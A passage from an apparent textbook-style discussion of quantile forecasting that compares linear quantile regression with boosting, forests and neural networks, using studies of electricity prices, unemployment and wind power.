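Gradient boosting can minimise the pinball loss directly. It starts from a constant forecast and adds many small trees, each correcting errors that remain. At each step the algorithm codes outcomes above the current forecast as τ and those below as τ − 1, then fits a small tree to these codes. If 30 of the 100 cases in a leaf exceed their 0.9 quantile forecasts, the codes average 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is the excess of the exceedance rate over the intended 10%. The algorithm then raises the forecast in that leaf slightly. In effect, it searches for groups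 of cases whose exceedance rates differ from the intended rate. With enough steps it would also correct groups whose exceedances were due to chance, so forecasters use later data to choose the number of steps.

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

$$h=a(Wx+b),\qquad \hat q_\tau(x)=\gamma'h+c,$$

where $W$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $c$ are coefficients and $a$ is a fixed function applied to each element. If $a(z)=z$, the forecast is a weighted sum of the predictors, so linear quantile regression is a special case. If $a(z)=\max(0,z)$, each element of $h$ is a broken-line term like those in a spline. The difference is that the training procedure chooses where the line bends and which combination of predictors it depends on. The loss is no longer convex in the coefficients, so two training runs can end at different fits.

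A network can also forecast several quantiles at once. In *Beyond MSE*, van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026) forecast the next hour of rain over the Netherlands from 18 radar maps. They trained one network on the sum of weighted pinball losses at τ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. Its median forecast had a mean squared error 8.6% lower than that of the same network trained on squared error. They suggest that learning the upper quantiles helped the network find features that also improved the median. Separate linear fits at each level cannot share information in this way. The study did not include a linear model, and a plain one would hardly be practical, since the 18 maps contain about 1.5 million numbers and each pixel's forecast would need a coefficient for every number.

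A pretrained forecaster is a large network trained on series from many fields. Users apply it to their own series without refitting it. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0, both from 2025, use the pinball loss at several quantile levels. Backtests of such models need particular care because the training data may include the test period.

### Forests and lines on South Australian prices

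In the rolling test of day-ahead forecasts described earlier, Cornell and colleagues compared linear quantile regression with forests on five-minute prices from one of the most volatile electricity markets in the world. In each year from 2018 to 2021, the standard deviation of the price was between 236 and 452 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, but the median distance from the median price was at most 30 dollars. Most prices were therefore close to the median, and a few were extremely high.

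All models used the price at the same time one day and one week earlier, the day of the week, the time of day, and weather forecasts for three places. The linear model also used hand-chosen nonlinear terms: the squares of temperature and wind speed, and a sixth-degree polynomial in the time of day. The forests came in three versions, trained on the latest month, three months, or year of data.

Before training, the researchers replaced price spikes with the last ordinary price. A positive price counted as a spike if it exceeded the sum of two 0.975 quantiles, one from the past year and one from the past month. With quantiles of 150 and 200 dollars, for example, any price above 350 dollars was a spike. This filter improved most models' forecasts for quantile levels between 0.10 and 0.95. After forecasting, the researchers smoothed each series over an hour and shifted it according to the most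 recent forecast errors, which typically lowered the loss by another 1 to 2.5%.

These are the average pinball losses over the four years:

| τ | Linear | Best forest | Forest relative to linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 9.87 | 10.06 | +1.9% |
| 0.05 | 11.36 | 11.56 | +1.8% |
| 0.10 | 13.64 | 13.71 | +0.5% |
| 0.25 | 17.96 | 17.90 | −0.3% |
| 0.50 | 20.99 | 21.06 | +0.3% |
| 0.75 | 20.31 | 20.34 | +0.1% |
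| 0.90 | 17.11 | 16.88 | −1.3% |
| 0.95 | 14.85 | 14.49 | −2.4% |
| 0.975 | 12.98 | 12.67 | −2.4% |

The linear model had the lower loss at five levels and the forests at four. The table uses the best of three forests at each level, which slightly favours the forests because nobody could have known in advance which one would have the lowest loss.

Cornell and colleagues conclude that much of the nonlinearity is in the outer quantiles. Their results at the upper levels support this, but those at the lower levels are hard to interpret. Negative spikes became frequent in the later years, and the filter had removed them from the training data, so none of the models could forecast them well. The researchers warn that this skews the results at low levels. They report no significance test comparing the linear model with the forests, so it is unclear whether gaps of 2% or less would recur in other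 years.

The linear model had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of any single model, at 38.14 against 38.51 for the one-year forest. But the three-month forest, whose CRPS was 38.91, had a slightly lower plain average of the nine pinball losses, at 15.42 against 15.45 for the linear model. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the study turned nine quantiles into a complete distribution.

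At the median, the choice of training window mattered more than the choice of model. The forest trained on one year of data had a loss of 21.18, 1.7% lower than the 21.55 of the forest trained on one month. Around the start of 2020, when the pandemic changed the market, the one-month forest was more accurate until the one-year window contained enough data from the new conditions.

Every model's intervals contained too few of the actual prices. The linear model's 95% interval contained 89.1% of prices, and the best forest's contained 89.5%. Both models' 90% intervals contained 84.1%. The spike filter probably contributed, since removing the highest prices from the training data lowers the fitted upper quantiles. Using a forest does not protect against this or against drift.

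### Quantile regression averaging

Linear quantile regression can also combine the forecasts of other models. Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced this method, called quantile regression averaging, in the mid-2010s. The predictors are the point forecasts $m_1,\dots,m_k$ of several models, and the combined quantile forecast is

$$\hat q_\tau=\beta_1(\tau)\,m_1+\dots+\beta_k(\tau)\,m_k .$$

The weights are chosen to minimise the pinball loss on recent data and need not sum to one. If two models forecast prices of 80 and 100, weights of 0.5 and 0.8 give a forecast of 120 for the quantile at τ = 0.9. The individual models can be nonlinear, so a linear combination of their forecasts may be adequate even when the outcome depends on the original predictors in a complicated way. Combining forecasts like this is also convenient, because many organisations already have several point forecasts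 but no quantile forecasts.

The top two teams in the price contest of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used variants of this method. The Électricité de France team mentioned earlier came first.

A set of point forecasts describes the centre of the distribution better than its spread. On the South Australian data, basic averaging improved on the best single model between the 0.25 and 0.90 levels but did worse at the three lowest levels and the two highest. The extension by Cornell and colleagues replaces the median forecasts with forecasts of the target quantile. For the 0.95 quantile, it combines forecasts of that quantile from the linear model and the three forests with a point forecast from a fifth model.

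The extended method had the lowest loss at every level, tying with basic averaging at the median, where the two use the same inputs. Its loss was 1.5% to 3.1% below that of the best single model. At seven of the nine levels, this reduction was larger than the difference between the linear model and the best forest, so combining them usually reduced loss more than choosing the better of the two. Coverage of the 95% interval also improved, but only to 90.8%.

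One simulation estimated what these gains are worth to ten homes with solar panels, which charged and discharged their batteries according to different price forecasts over 12 weeks of 2021. With the extended method, the homes paid on average 1.24 Australian dollars a week less than with the market operator's forecasts, but only 4 cents a week less than with basic averaging. The extended method and basic averaging nevertheless differed significantly in pinball loss at every quantile level except the median. The battery schedule used the expected price, so the simulation did not test whether better outer quantiles would help someone who needs them.

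### Better predictors as a substitute for flexibility

Electricity firms in Great Britain that consume or generate more or less than they contracted for settle the difference at the imbalance price. This price behaves differently depending on whether the grid has too much or too little power, so its gap from the day-ahead price has a two-peaked distribution. In *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting*, Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues (2026) forecast that gap up to an hour before delivery. They trained and tuned their models on data from 2020 to 2022, tested them on 2023 and refitted them every month.

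The linear model was a quantile regression with a lasso penalty, fitted at 19 levels. The main competing model used a logistic regression to estimate the probability of each grid condition, then boosted trees to forecast the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each condition. The trees minimised the CRPS instead of the pinball loss at separate levels. Both models could use details of recent trades in the continuous market, as well as public data on demand, wind, outages and earlier prices.

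The benchmark was an ordinary linear quantile regression on the public data alone. These are the reductions in average pinball loss compared with it:

| Model | Data | 15.5 minutes ahead | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted mixture | Public | 18.5% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Linear with lasso | Public and trades | 20.4% | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Boosted mixture | Public and trades | 20.2% | 16.6% | 9.6% |

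With public data alone, the boosted mixture was far better than the linear model. Adding the trades made the two practically equal at the shortest horizon. Stylpnopoulos and colleagues describe trade data and flexibility as partial substitutes. This makes sense if recent trade prices already reflect what traders know about wind, demand and outages, leaving a simpler relationship for the model to capture. In the linear model, the highest and lowest recent trade prices were the most important predictors of the highest and lowest quantiles, respectively.

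The benchmark had no curved terms or interactions, so the table may overstate how much flexibility a model needs to use the public data well. An hour ahead, the boosted mixture's loss was 2.9% below that of the linear model with lasso, even with the trade data. The mixture's calibration was slightly worse at that horizon, but the 19 lasso fits took five to ten times as long to tune and train.

In the same study, a lasso regression for the mean, with normal errors of constant spread, had a loss only 2.2% below the benchmark's at the shortest horizon and 11.9% above it an hour ahead. When the quantiles of past errors were added to the same point forecasts instead, the loss was 17.1% below the benchmark's at the shortest horizon and 1.8% below it an hour ahead. Both versions used the same linear forecast of the centre, so the whole improvement came from replacing the normal distribution.

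He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, found something similar for monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1871 to 2023. They compared four network designs, including a linear one, but trained none on the pinball loss. When each network forecast a single number with a fixed spread around it, their CRPS differed by less than 1 percentage point. Letting the networks forecast a mixture of four normal distributions improved CRPS by 3.7 points on average. A linear model may therefore perform poorly because of its assumed error distribution, and linear quantile regression does not assume one.

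### Growth at risk and the value of penalties

Macroeconomists have only a few hundred months of data but more than a hundred possible predictors. In 2019 Tobias Adrian and colleagues showed that the risk of very low growth in the United States varies a great deal over time and that financial conditions help predict it. They called the low quantile of future growth "growth at risk". Others have since applied the idea to other countries and to inflation and unemployment.

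Researchers disagree about how well these forecasts work on new data. In 2021 Christian Brownlees and André Souza tested them on 24 countries and found that a standard volatility model, which uses only past growth, did about as well as linear quantile regression with financial predictors. The relationship between the predictors and the outcome may also be too complicated for a linear model. Some economists have used forests to forecast euro-area inflation because they expect the effect of financial conditions to depend on how high inflation already is.

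Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, tested whether nonlinearity improves forecasts of the change in American unemployment one month ahead. They used 130 economic and financial series beginning in 1960. They trained neural networks with up to two hidden layers on the pinball loss, with a penalty on the squared coefficients. When the function $a$ is linear, the same program becomes a penalised linear quantile regression. They chose the settings using forecasts for 1980 to 1999 and tested the resulting models on later years, up to 2024.

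For the upper quantiles, which describe the risk of rising unemployment, both models did better than quantiles that ignore the predictors. The table shows the reduction in loss on the later data, using for each model the degree of complexity that had worked best before 2000:

| τ | Linear | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| 0.90 | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.95 | 28.2% | 17.4% |

The network was better at one quantile level and the linear model at two. At τ = 0.90 and 0.95, the standard errors of the reductions in the table are between 8 and 14 percentage points, too large to show that either model is better. Chi and colleagues plotted the two models' forecasts over time and found them nearly identical. Forecasts of unemployment a year ahead and of industrial production led to the same conclusion. Neither model had much predictive power in the lower quantiles.

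The penalty made far more difference than the choice between a linear model and a network. Without the penalty, the linear model's loss at τ = 0.95 was 28% higher than that of the quantile without predictors, and the network's was 30% higher. This is an extreme case of overfitting, since the first fits had fewer than two observations per predictor.

The test used only small networks, with at most eight units in a layer, and its data included later revisions that a forecaster could not have seen at the time. Larger models do not necessarily do better, though. Chi and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison on similar data in which forecasting models adapted from large language models did not outperform linear methods. That comparison predates Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0, so it provides little evidence about the newer pretrained models.

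### Wind power, where the curve is built in

A wind turbine produces no power in a light breeze. As the wind strengthens, its output rises steeply, then levels off at full capacity. Every quantile of the output is therefore a strongly curved function of wind speed, which should favour a flexible model.

In *Smooth Pinball Neural Network for Probabilistic Forecasting of Wind Power*, Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues (2017) compared linear and flexible models on ten wind farms from the 2014 competition. For each month of 2013, they trained the models on the previous two months, about 1,440 hours, and forecast hourly output from weather forecasts. Their neural network had 20 hidden units and used a smoothed pinball loss. The other models included linear quantile regression with a ridge penalty and a kernel method, which, like the network, can fit curves and interactions.

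The network had a lower loss than the linear model at all ten farms, by 5% to 7%. The linear model beat the kernel method at all ten, by 2.5% on average, so the ability to fit curves did not guarantee better forecasts. Compared with forecasting from the distribution of all past output, the linear model reduced the loss by 46% and the network by 49%, so most of the improvement came from using the weather forecasts, even in a linear model.

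Hatalis and colleagues describe how they tuned the network but don't say whether they tuned the other models as carefully. Uneven tuning may have widened the network's lead. They also did not test a linear model with splines in wind speed, which could follow the turbine's power curve. The 5% to 7% difference may therefore be due more to leaving out a known curve than to using a network.

Like the additive models described earlier, forests have done well at forecasting electricity load. Three of the nine finalists in the 2017 edition of the competition, which covered load, used some form of quantile forest.

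### What decides which model wins

The network beat the linear model on 1,440 hours of wind data but not on several hundred months of unemployment data, and the number of observations alone does not explain the difference. The wind forecasters also had many more observations per predictor. They had about 120 if they gave all models the same 12 predictors as the network, while the unemployment forecasters had between four and six during the test period. The wind predictors were also far more informative. They roughly halved the loss, while the economic ones reduced it by at most 7% at the median. When a relationship is that weak, it is hard to tell from the data whether it is curved.

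The evidence is clearest for the choice of predictors, because the British imbalance study varied them while keeping the model the same. A linear model does well if its predictors already capture the complicated part of the relationship, as recent trades did in Britain and the hand-made polynomial probably did, at least partly, in South Australia. If the predictors are raw measurements such as wind speed, the model itself has to fit the curve.

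There is less evidence on how the forecast horizon affects the comparison. In the imbalance study, the flexible model tied with the linear one at 15.5 minutes and did slightly better at an hour. The trade data become less informative further from delivery, which could explain the change, but the result comes from one market in one year.

In South Australia, flexible models improved on linear quantile regression more at high quantile levels, as we would expect from the earlier example of price spikes. The unemployment forecasts showed no such pattern.

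A forecaster can separate some of these explanations by fitting three models to the same predictors over the same training windows: a plain linear quantile regression, one with splines, and a forest or boosted trees. If the spline model forecasts as well as the trees, the plain linear model was missing curved effects of single predictors. If the trees still forecast clearly better on later data, interactions are the likely reason. The forecaster can then use the trees to choose a few products of predictors and add them to the linear model to test whether it can capture those interactions too.
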